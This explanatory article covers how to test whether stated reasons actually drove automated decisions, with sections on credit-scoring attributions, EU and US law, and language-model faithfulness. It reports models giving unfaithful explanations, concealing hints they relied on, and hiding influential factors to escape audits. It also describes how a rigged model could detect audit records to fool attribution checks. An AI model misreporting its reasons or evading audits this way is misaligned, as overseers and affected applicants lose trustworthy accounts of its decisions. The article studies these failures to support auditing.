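A correct decision can have an unsupported reason. The bank might block a stolen card but cite a payment count that doesn't match the log. CliniCARE-Bench measured how often something similar happens in audits of hospital records.

Clinicians wrote a list of required findings for each scenario, and a list of prohibited shortcuts, such as inferring a medical event from an administrative code alone. Four of the sixteen systems show how differently the measures can come out:

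| System | Correct verdicts (%) | Correct and free of prohibited shortcuts (%) | Claims supported by cited evidence (%) | Required findings covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 96.4 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 90.3 | 60.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5 | 54.1 | 94.0 | 76.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was within four points of the best system on verdicts, but it covered only 60.4% of the findings the verdicts depended on, and about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. Kimi K2.7 Code supported its claims more often than Claude Opus 5 but reached fewer correct verdicts. Across all sixteen systems, systems with better-supported claims were not more accurate (rank correlation −0.28). In the cirrhosis case, three systems correctly answered that data were lacking without completing any of the five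 steps the clinicians required.

The last two columns of the table average over both right and wrong verdicts, so they can't show how many correct verdicts lacked evidence. The shortcut figures measure this more directly, though they too come from a language-model judge. A vote of three AI systems, one using GPT-5.5, determined most of the "correct" verdicts. Clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with 64 of 70, so differences of a few points between systems mean little, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of nearly 15 points is harder to dismiss.

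### Running the rule on the supported facts

A system can find the right facts and still misapply the rule. When the clinicians marked errors in the reports of the three voting systems, misapplied criteria were the most common type in both samples (38% and 53% of errors), ahead of missed evidence (24% in both).

The test for rule sufficiency is to take the version of the rule that was in force, enter only the supported facts, and see whether it gives the same decision. The bank's rule is:

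```text
block if payments_in_10_minutes > 4 and device_age_hours < 24
```

With the supported count of three, the first condition is false, so the supported facts do not justify the block.

When a fact is undetermined, the checker should run the rule on every value that the evidence permits, because the result may be the same for all of them. If the log didn't mark retries, the true count for this card could be anything from three to five. The rule would allow the payment at three and block it at five, so sufficiency would be undetermined. But if the log held eight messages, of which at most two could be retries, the count would be at least six, and the rule would block the payment whatever the exact count was.

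The checker also needs the whole rule, including any exceptions, which may be in another document. In CliniCARE-Bench, the systems cited on average between 40.7% and 70.3% of the documents that governed a case.

### An alarm that needed three reasons

Many systems add up contributions from several rules and compare the total with a threshold. A reason that cites only the largest contribution may be true even if that contribution alone would not reach the threshold. Ji and colleagues tested for this in all 5,725 alarms that their inspection software raised, by setting the contributions of the uncited rules to zero and recalculating the score. The highest-scoring rule was enough on its own in all but 17 alarms.

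Each rule contributes a number *z*, which is zero if the photograph shows no unusual deviation. The score is

*S* = max *z* + 0.01 × Σ*z*,

the largest contribution plus 1% of the sum of all contributions. The software raises an alarm only if *S* is strictly greater than the threshold. All 17 alarms came from photographs of tapes, where three rules contributed 4.044522 each and the threshold was 4.125413.

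| Rules cited | Calculation | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.044522 + 0.01 × 4.044522 | 4.084968 | No |
| Two | 4.044522 + 0.01 × 8.089045 | 4.125413 | No, equal to the threshold |
| Three | 4.044522 + 0.01 × 12.133567 | 4.165858 | Yes |

The exact tie with two rules is probably not a coincidence. For the tape photographs, the threshold is the highest score among ten normal photographs set aside for calibration, and the contributions can take only certain values. The number 4.044522 is ln 21 + 1, the formula's value for a count that is off by one when none of 20 normal reference photographs showed any deviation. A calibration photograph with two such deviations would therefore score exactly 4.125413. If the software raised alarms at scores equal to the threshold, two rules would be enough to raise one.

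The three stated reasons were a green-tape count of zero instead of one, a red-tape count of two instead of one, and a missing measurement. The software could have produced all three by mistaking one green tape for a red one, so they may not be independent evidence.

Failures were rare (0.3% of alarms), partly because this formula weights the largest contribution about a hundred times as heavily as any other. A single factor would be insufficient much more often in a credit score that adds many contributions of similar size.

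An alarm can have a sufficient set of reasons and still be wrong. The software raised false alarms on 11.36% of the normal photographs in the larger of its two datasets, and the method finds a sufficient set for those as well. Setting a contribution to zero changes the formula's result but not the photograph, so it is a narrower test than a counterfactual test, which changes the input.

### Logic-based rule checkers

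A reason or rule written in prose has to be translated before software can run it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the customer's policy becomes formal logic rules and a list of variables. Language models translate the text being checked into premises (the conditions) and claims (the statements to test), and the service uses logic to check whether the premises and rules together imply the claims.

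Suppose the bank writes, "We blocked the card under the velocity rule because of five payments in ten minutes from a device three hours old." The premises would be the payment count, the time window and the device age, and the claim would be that the rule justifies the block. The result is "valid", because the count is more than 4 and the device age is less than 24 hours. The service doesn't recount the payments, and according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, it ignores any text that the developer has tagged as a grounding source. "Valid" therefore means only that the stated facts are enough to justify the block under the rule. To test the block against the true facts, a checker has to enter three, the payment count that the data supports.

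With three payments, the result depends on how the bank wrote the rule. If the policy allows a velocity block only when there are more than four payments, the result is "invalid". If it says only that more than four payments lead to a block, three payments neither require a block nor rule one out, and the result is "satisfiable", meaning the claim is true under some conditions but not others. The original reason, "five payments, device three hours old", would also be satisfiable because it leaves out the ten-minute window. For a satisfiable result, the service helps users find missing conditions by returning one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, such as five payments spread over three hours.

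The proof is reliable only if the translation is correct. "Device three hours old" could mean that the phone is new to the bank or that the customer bought it three hours ago. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that the service translates with several language models and returns "translation ambiguous" instead of a verdict if their agreement falls below a confidence threshold. But the models could agree on the wrong meaning, and the service would then give a verdict on a statement the bank never made. For this reason, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends testing the rules and the translation separately.

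The service may leave some text untranslated. If the bank's reason adds "and the customer didn't answer our call", but the policy has no variable for calls, the service lists that part as untranslated. A "valid" result doesn't cover it. The remaining results are "impossible" (the premises contradict each other, or the rules conflict), "too complex" and "no translations".

AWS advises treating text that returns "no translations" as off-topic, so the application can show it to the user without this check. That may suit a chatbot, but in a decision record it leaves the stated reason untested. The service can also skip the check without an error if the developer forgets to tag the text, and the only sign is a usage counter that reads zero.

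A bank that stores the count and the device's age as numbers can avoid the translation by running the engine's own rule on the recounted values.

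## Testing whether the stated factors drove a scoring model

The bank could rerun its velocity rule, but a lender's scoring model has no such written rule. It estimates the probability of default from the applicant's whole credit record. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above a cutoff and names a few factors in the refusal letter.

Suppose the letter names a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, and the credit file confirms both. To find out whether either one raised the score, a checker has to change those inputs and run the model again. The answer depends on the replacement values, which inputs change together, and exactly what the letter claims.

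### Dividing a score among its factors

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. The method compares the refused applicant with a *reference*, an applicant the lender would approve, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors.

On a simple scorecard, this takes one multiplication per factor. If each late payment adds 0.5 to the score, and the applicant has three late payments and the reference has one, late payments account for 1.0 of the difference between their scores.

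The division is harder when factors interact. A high card balance might matter little in a long credit history and a lot in a short one, so its effect depends on the history that the calculation combines it with. For two factors, Nair and colleagues move from the refused record to the reference one factor at a time. Write *f*(*d*₁, *d*₂) for the refused applicant's score and *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂) for the reference's. There are two possible orders:

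- If factor 1 changes first, it accounts for *f*(*d*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *d*₂), and factor 2 accounts for the remaining *f*(*r*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂).
- If factor 2 changes first, it accounts for *f*(*d*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*d*₁, *r*₂), and factor 1 accounts for the remaining *f*(*d*₁, *r*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂).

Either order adds up to the whole difference, but a factor's share can depend on when it changes. The method therefore averages the two:

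*E*₁ = ½ {[*f*(*d*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *d*₂)] + [*f*(*d*₁, *r*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂)]}

*E*₂ = ½ {[*f*(*d*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*d*₁, *r*₂)] + [*f*(*r*₁, *d*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂)]}

These averages are *Shapley attributions*, named after the author of a 1953 formula for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. With *K* factors, the share of factor *k* is

*E*ₖ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*! ] × [*f*(*S* and *k*) − *f*(*S*)],

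where the sum covers every set *S* of other factors, and *f*(*S*) is the score of a record that has the refused applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *k*.

The calculation requires only runs of the model. Two factors require four runs, three require eight, and each additional factor doubles the number. Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the log odds of default, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], among the factors instead of the probability *p*, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. The lender then names the factors with the largest shares.

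### The same reason in two different models

An applicant has two factors that count against her, a short credit history (A) and heavy use of existing credit (B). The reference record has neither. One version of the model gives a denial score of 0.9 to any record with at least one of these factors, and the other gives it only to records with both. In both versions, all other records score 0.1, and the lender refuses applicants who score above 0.5.

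| Factors left in the record | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If either factor alone is enough, A's Shapley attribution is ½[(0.9 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0.1)] = 0.4. If both factors are needed, it is ½[(0.9 − 0.1) + (0.1 − 0.1)] = 0.4. B gets the same share, so the attributions are the same in both models and add up to the full difference of 0.8. But removing A gets the applicant her loan only if both factors are needed.

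Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine the measures that researchers use to test such reasons. Two of them apply to a set *R* of named factors in a record *x* with score *s*(*x*):

Sufficiency(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

Comprehensiveness(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

A good result is a low sufficiency value, which means the named factors alone nearly reproduce the score, and a high comprehensiveness value, which means the score falls without them. Researchers designed both measures for text, where a program can delete words. A credit model needs a value in every field, so removing a factor means replacing its value with the reference's.

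| Result for the reason "A" | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 (best) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 (worst) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Shapley attribution | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Decision once A is removed | Still refused | Approved |

If either factor alone is enough for a refusal, the reason "A" gets the best possible score on one measure and the worst on the other. Both scores are correct, because A was enough to refuse this applicant, but the lender would also have refused her without it.

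This complicates the counterfactual test. If a checker removes A, sees the refusal stand and concludes that A played no part, the same reasoning would rule out B, leaving nothing to explain the refusal. The checker should therefore also remove both factors together. In both models, the reason "A and B" has the best possible scores here, a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, but the applicant can't tell from it whether she has to fix one factor or both.

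A third measure, infidelity, tests the numbers attached to the factors:

Infidelity(*φ*) = average over *I* of (*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *φ* is the list of attributions and *I* is a change to the record. The term *φ*·*I* is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. A lower value is better because it means the two are closer.

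Each factor counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The Shapley attributions predict that removing either factor alone lowers the score by 0.4. The actual fall is 0 in the model where either factor is enough and 0.8 in the model where both are needed. The prediction is therefore off by 0.4 in both models, and the infidelity is 0.16 in each.

The tester's choice of changes also matters. Suppose either factor alone is enough for a refusal, and a rival explanation gives both factors an attribution of zero. The rival correctly predicts the effect of removing either factor alone, so its infidelity is 0, compared with 0.16 for the Shapley attributions, even though it identifies no cause for the refusal. If the tester also removes both factors together and weights the three changes equally, the rival's infidelity rises to 0.21, while that of the Shapley attributions falls to 0.11.

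### Three measures, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these disagreements can occur within a single model. In their example, a model uses four factors to produce a score of 20, and they compare three explanations that rank the factors differently. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on each explanation's top two factors.

| Top two factors | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
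|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation that ranks factors 1 and 2 highest has zero infidelity because its attributions (12, 3, 2 and 1) exactly match how far the score falls when each factor is removed alone. But factors 1 and 2 do badly on sufficiency, because a record with only those two left scores 1 out of 20. Removing factors 3 and 4 together leaves that same record, so they look decisive on comprehensiveness, even though removing either one alone lowers the score by at most two points. A lender who can choose the measure can therefore decide which of these explanations counts as the most faithful.

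Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to the explanations themselves, because a list of factors doesn't settle what it claims. "Refused because of A" could mean that A was enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on A. A list of attributions could be a prediction of how the score responds to each change, or only a ranking. Before testing, somebody has to make three choices, which together form what they call a faithfulness specification:

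- the *comparisons*, meaning the altered records on which to run the model;
- the *assessment*, meaning what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- the *aggregation*, meaning how to combine the results into one number.

They rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations, which makes the differences between the measures easy to see. For example, comprehensiveness and AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) both reward a fall in the score, but comprehensiveness removes one set of factors, while AOPC averages over larger and larger sets. Another measure, PGI, adds random noise to the most important factors and counts any change in the score, up or down.

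They conclude that the measures test different claims, so more precise measurement won't make them agree. Part of this conclusion follows from which measures they included. Their form covers only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes tests that retrain the model without a factor, as well as the view that an explanation must follow the model's internal computation. Measures selected this way were likely to share one idea of accuracy and differ in the details. The restriction does little harm for credit refusals, where the lender acts on the score and the applicant wants to know what produced it. The useful question in those cases is which claim a refusal letter makes, and the law partly answers it.

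### What US law requires of a refusal letter

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses an application to send an *adverse action notice*. The notice must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. According to the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A notice that gives a short credit history as a reason therefore breaks the rule if the model never used that factor, even if the applicant's credit history is short.

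The regulation is much stricter about accuracy than about detail. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a creditor may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", because the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In practice, notices give no more than four reasons. A letter naming A and B would be acceptable in both versions of the worked example, although the applicant would have to fix both factors in one version and only one factor in the other.

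Regulation B doesn't define "principal", but its official interpretation gives two example methods for identifying the principal reasons. In both, the creditor names the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below average. One method uses the average among people who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A scorecard adds up the points, so an applicant's shortfall on a factor is also how much her score would rise if she had the average points on it. A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so lenders turn to methods such as Shapley attribution.

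Barocas and colleagues contrast principal reasons, the factors that weighed most against an applicant, with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have led to approval. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is a typical principal reason, and the counterfactual version might be that $5,000 more in income would have been enough. A principal reason may be something the applicant can't fix soon. Either kind can be poor advice, because changing one input sometimes changes others. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises her income but restarts her length of employment, so her next application may also fail.

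The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) clarified in a 2022 circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms, and it issued another circular on notices in 2023. Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB withdrew both in 2025, along with much other guidance. The statute, the notice requirements in Regulation B and the official interpretation remain in force, so a lender with a complex model has the same duty as before but can no longer cite the circulars as the regulator's reading of it.

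The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments remove the "effects test" (under which a policy could be discriminatory because of its results alone), narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes concerns adverse action notices.

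### Which approved applicant to compare with

Shanklin and colleagues use these rules to examine the Wells Fargo method. They first work out what test of faithfulness the method implicitly applies. For a notice *N* that names *k* factors, choosing the largest Shapley attributions turns out to be the same as choosing the notice with the highest

Corr( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *D* replaced), |*N* ∩ *D*| / *k* ),

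where *D* is a randomly drawn group of factors that take the reference's values, and Corr is the correlation over many such draws, weighted to match the Shapley formula. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when *D* contains more of the factors that the notice names. Two choices inside this test then need a justification: the reference, and the treatment of interactions.

Shanklin and colleagues prefer to use an approved applicant close to the cutoff as the reference. The notice has to explain why the applicant was denied, and a comparison with someone who passed easily would highlight differences that weren't necessary for approval. One of the regulation's two example methods also uses people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

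Even when the references are all near the cutoff, the choice among them can change the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested this on simulated credit records with a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 approved references whose risk was at or just below the cutoff. They chose the references at random from that band or by similarity, measured by how often the model's trees sorted the two people into the same final group. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%.

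For one applicant, the attributions (in log odds) came out as follows:

| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| References' average use of their credit limit | 53% | 27% |
| References with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution to late payments | **1.87** | 0.61 |
| Attribution to revolving credit (such as cards) | −0.07 | **1.14** |
| Attribution to the age of the credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
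| Total difference in score, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The applicant has an account at least 90 days overdue and uses 53% of her credit limit. Her record and the model are the same in both columns; only the references differ. The random references also use 53% of their limits, so her card use has little effect on the comparison and late payments rank first. The similar references all have overdue accounts too, but they use only 27% of their limits, so revolving credit ranks first.

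In both cases the attributions add up exactly to the difference in score, so a validator that checks only the total would pass both letters. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that a matching total confirms only that the chosen difference was divided up correctly, and does not support the choice of reference. They picked this applicant because her attributions changed unusually much, and the 32% comes from a simulation, so neither figure is an estimate for real lenders. The example is still a warning to any lender that treats a matching total as proof of the stated reasons.

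With the random references, the second-largest attribution is to the age of the credit file, although the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. The calculation is correct, because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built a model in which a young file lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit. But a lender that named two factors would write "length of credit history". The regulation doesn't require it to say whether the history was too long or too short, so the applicant would probably conclude, wrongly, that hers was too short.

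The attribution also depends on how the lender groups the inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the credit limit, the balance and the percentage used as one block, because changing only one would create an impossible record. The block then gets a single attribution, which doesn't show whether the letter should name a high balance or a low limit.

A faithful reason may also be weaker evidence of default than its share of the score suggests. Among the refused applicants, revolving credit accounted for 0.42 of the score difference on average. Given the rest of the record, it added only 0.19 to the evidence that they would default, partly because late payments and recent credit inquiries provide much of the same information. The two numbers come from different comparisons, so the gap doesn't prove a fault in the model. Lenders need separate tests to check whether the model relied on a factor and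 whether it was right to do so.

### Factors that matter only together

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of an interaction in which Shapley attribution leaves out the most useful information. A short credit history and heavy use of credit raise the log odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent inquiries add 2.5.

Shapley attribution splits the joint effect into two shares of 2, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the applicant's credit use alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the credit bureau had recorded her card balance wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it, although one purpose of these notices is to help people find such errors.

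Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. In one version of the worked example, either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, so removing only one changes nothing and both factors would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement. They argue that a lender who uses Shapley attribution has to justify why a factor's share of the difference should determine which reasons applicants see, and that the regulation doesn't provide that justification.

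Until somebody does, a lender could run both calculations and flag any factor that ranks high in only one. In this example, those factors would be credit history and credit use, and a person could then decide whether the notice should mention them.

### A refusal after a good score

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced the same problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the company gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

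According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw this as a clear indication that the information was contrary to the facts. The Court of Justice made no such finding, because it interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court. If the Vienna court's account is right, CK could tell something was wrong without access to the model, because a very good score can't by itself explain a refusal for poor credit. Most applicants have no such clue, since a false reason is usually consistent with the decision.

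On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held (case C-203/22) that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A plausible account of how such scores generally work would therefore not be enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step.

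*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. From this counterfactual, the applicant in the worked example would learn whether removing A alone would have been enough, which a US notice may leave out.

CK may be able to understand an explanation that nobody can verify. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the data it used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. This is close to what a tester needs for a counterfactual test. Where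 a company claims that the material contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

### Reasons chosen to look innocent

So far we have assumed that the lender wants to give the right reasons. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender who chooses which factors to disclose can do so for its own benefit. Shanklin and colleagues cite an earlier argument that when explanations are ambiguous, providers can pick ones that are hard to contest. The formulas above show how a lender could do this without making any arithmetic errors.

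The easiest way to keep a factor out of the stated reasons is to choose a reference applicant who has the same value for it as the refused applicant. Each bracket in the Shapley formula measures how the score changes when only that factor switches from the reference's value to the refused applicant's. If the two values are the same, every bracket is zero, and so is the attribution. Suppose a model penalises certain neighbourhoods. If the lender compared each refused applicant with an approved one from the same neighbourhood, its letters would never mention neighbourhood, and the attributions would still add up to the difference in score.

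A lender could also change which factor ranks first by splitting one into several fields. Suppose late payments add 3 to the log odds and inquiries add 2, so late payments rank first. If the model instead receives late payments as two nearly identical fields that add 1.5 each, inquiries rank first. Combining related fields before calculating each factor's contribution prevents this.

A dishonest developer could go further and build the model to recognise the test. Suppose that a model refuses people because of their neighbourhood alone, with a score of 0.9 for the applicant's neighbourhood and 0.1 for the reference's. An honest calculation gives the neighbourhood an attribution of 0.8 and inquiries zero. But the calculation relies on mixed records, which combine one person's neighbourhood with the other's inquiries. With dozens of fields, many such mixtures would look unlike any real applicant.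 The developer could train the model to detect them and to score them by inquiries alone:

| Record | Honest model | Rigged model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's neighbourhood and inquiries | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Applicant's neighbourhood, reference's inquiries | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reference's neighbourhood, applicant's inquiries | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reference's neighbourhood and inquiries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the rigged model, inquiries get the full 0.8 and the neighbourhood gets zero. The reason "inquiries" also has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, so it passes both measures perfectly even though the lender refuses every real applicant because of where they live.

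Calculations done honestly also use implausible combinations of values, so finding such combinations doesn't prove dishonesty. Sudjianto and Burakov replaced whole blocks of related fields to keep the fields within each block consistent, but didn't check whether the resulting combinations across blocks could occur.

The lender can guard against convenient references and groupings by fixing both before it sees any cases and publishing them with its reasons. Shanklin and colleagues recommend this kind of disclosure for any test of faithfulness. An auditor can then repeat the calculation with other references, and should ask about any factor that ranks high under most of them but is missing from the letters.

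None of this exposes a rigged model, because every recalculation uses mixed records. The auditor has to compare real applicants who have similar records but come from different neighbourhoods. The developer can't disguise how the model treats real applicants without changing the decisions they wanted to hide. Close matches may be rare, so the auditor needs many records. These have to come from the system that made the decisions, since a lender could supply a cleaner copy of the model for the audit. The list of scores that the Austrian expert asked for could serve this purpose if it came with the data behind each score. Those data belong to other people, so under the Court of Justice's ruling an authority or court would have to see them first and decide what CK could see.

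## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons drove its decision

Unlike a credit model, which needs separate software to list its reasons, a language model can write its own. It produces the explanation by the same process as the decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this process gives the model no access to information about how it reached the decision. An explanation can therefore contain only true statements and fit the decision, yet omit the factors that determined it.

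*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a stated reason that did not drive the decision. GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The numbers were equal and the principle does support driving on, so checking the explanation against the facts and the principle would have found nothing wrong. But when the genders were swapped, so that driving on would kill the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men, against the principle it had cited.

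The same could happen at the bank. Suppose a language model reviews blocked cards and keeps one customer's card blocked, citing "five payments in ten minutes, device three hours old". This time both facts are true. But the file also contains her postcode, and nobody can tell from the stated reasons whether it affected the decision.

### Changing an input

The most direct test takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original file and keep the decision and the explanation.
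2. Replace one input, such as the postcode, with another plausible value.
3. Run the model again, and repeat with other replacement values.
4. If the decision changes, look for that input in the original explanation.

If a different postcode releases the card, the explanation has left out something the decision depended on.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the test with a hiring question in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. One candidate is a White man who arrives on time, the other is a Black woman who arrives five minutes late but has more experience, and the job requires punctuality. The model picks the man. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" leaves the answer unchanged, while removing the punctuality requirement reverses it. The paper defines a factor's influence as the probability that a replacement changes the answer, so in this example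 identity has an influence of 0 and the job requirement has an influence of 1. The result depends on which replacements the tester tries, just as the attribution of a credit decision depends on the reference applicant.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues hid cues in questions to push models towards an answer, then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. That same year, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it to see whether the answers changed. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that its results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed a hint they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases, and a 2026 study by Young that found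 faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 open models. Rates also depend on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models rarely follow planted cues, so tests that rely on them detect fewer and fewer unfaithful explanations, whether or not the explanations have improved.

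### An audit that rewards leaving reasons out

Each factor takes several runs to test, so an auditor with a limited budget might test mainly the factors the model reports as important. Zhang and colleagues show that this gives the model an incentive to report nothing.

In their set-up, the model reports a number *p* between 0 and 1 for each factor's influence. The auditor replaces the factor *n* times, finds the share *D* of replacements that changed the decision, and applies a penalty of (*p* − *D*)². If the true influence is Δ, the expected penalty is

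(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*.

An honest report makes the first term zero. The second term is noise from the small number of replacements, and it is present whenever the model is audited.

Suppose that the postcode and the device's age each have an influence of 0.5, and that the auditor can test one of them, with three replacements. An honest report costs 0.25/3, or about 0.083. A report of zero for both costs 0.25 + 0.083 if an audit takes place. Whether it does depends on the audit rule:

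| How the auditor picks the factor | Expected penalty for reporting 0.5 and 0.5 | Expected penalty for reporting 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported influence | 0.083 | 0 |
| At random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| At random for 10% of the budget, otherwise in proportion | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| At random for 30% of the budget, otherwise in proportion | 0.083 | 0.100 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for audits that ignore the report. They simulated an agent that always chooses the report with the best expected score. When audits followed the report, it reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and set the rest to zero. With 10% of the budget reserved, truthful reporting rose to about 98%.

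As the table shows, a random share of 10% isn't always enough. In this example it has to exceed 25%, although about 3% would be enough with thirty replacements per factor. This problem doesn't appear in the paper's hiring example, because every influence there is 0 or 1, which makes the noise term zero. An honest report then carries no penalty, and the model gains nothing by suppressing it, contrary to what the paper says.

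The study also tested five commercial language models. When a table showed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models nearly always hid their factors under the proportional rule and reported truthfully when audits ignored the report. Without the table, they adapted much less. The study is therefore weak evidence that current models hide factors to escape audits, but a developer who trained a model on audit scores would directly create that incentive. Random audits replace other audits, so they take little extra work. The bank should test the postcode in some cases even if no explanation mentions it.

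### Different reasons for the same decision

An explanation can also change when nothing in the file has changed. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, reanalysed runs in which four models each approved or declined 50 cases, three times per case, with the setting for random variation in their output at zero. Two models were from the Llama family and two from the GPT-OSS family, giving 100 model-case pairs per family. The decision varied in only 2 pairs in each family, but the text of the reasons varied in 40 for Llama and 24 for GPT-OSS.

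Ku and Siddiqui compared exact wording, so some of these differences may be trivial. But if a new reason appears after a checker changes the postcode, the checker should rerun the original file a few times, because the reason might have appeared without the change. The bank also has to store each explanation when the model writes it, since asking again later may produce a different one.

These results don't apply to the reason codes of a deterministic controller, unless a language model chooses the codes. Such a controller always returns the same code for the same inputs, so if its counter mistakenly includes retries, repeating the run will repeat the error without exposing it. The checker has to examine the rule and the data.

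All of these tests require the model that made the decision, and it may no longer be available when a customer complains. For the 22 retired models on Siddiqui's list, the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months. When Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-OSS 120B, one of the replacements recommended by the hosting company Groq, 19 of the 50 decisions differed. The two models ran with different length limits and reasoning settings, which may explain some of the differences. Still, a test on the replacement can't establish why the old model blocked a card.

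### Editing a checklist that determines the answer

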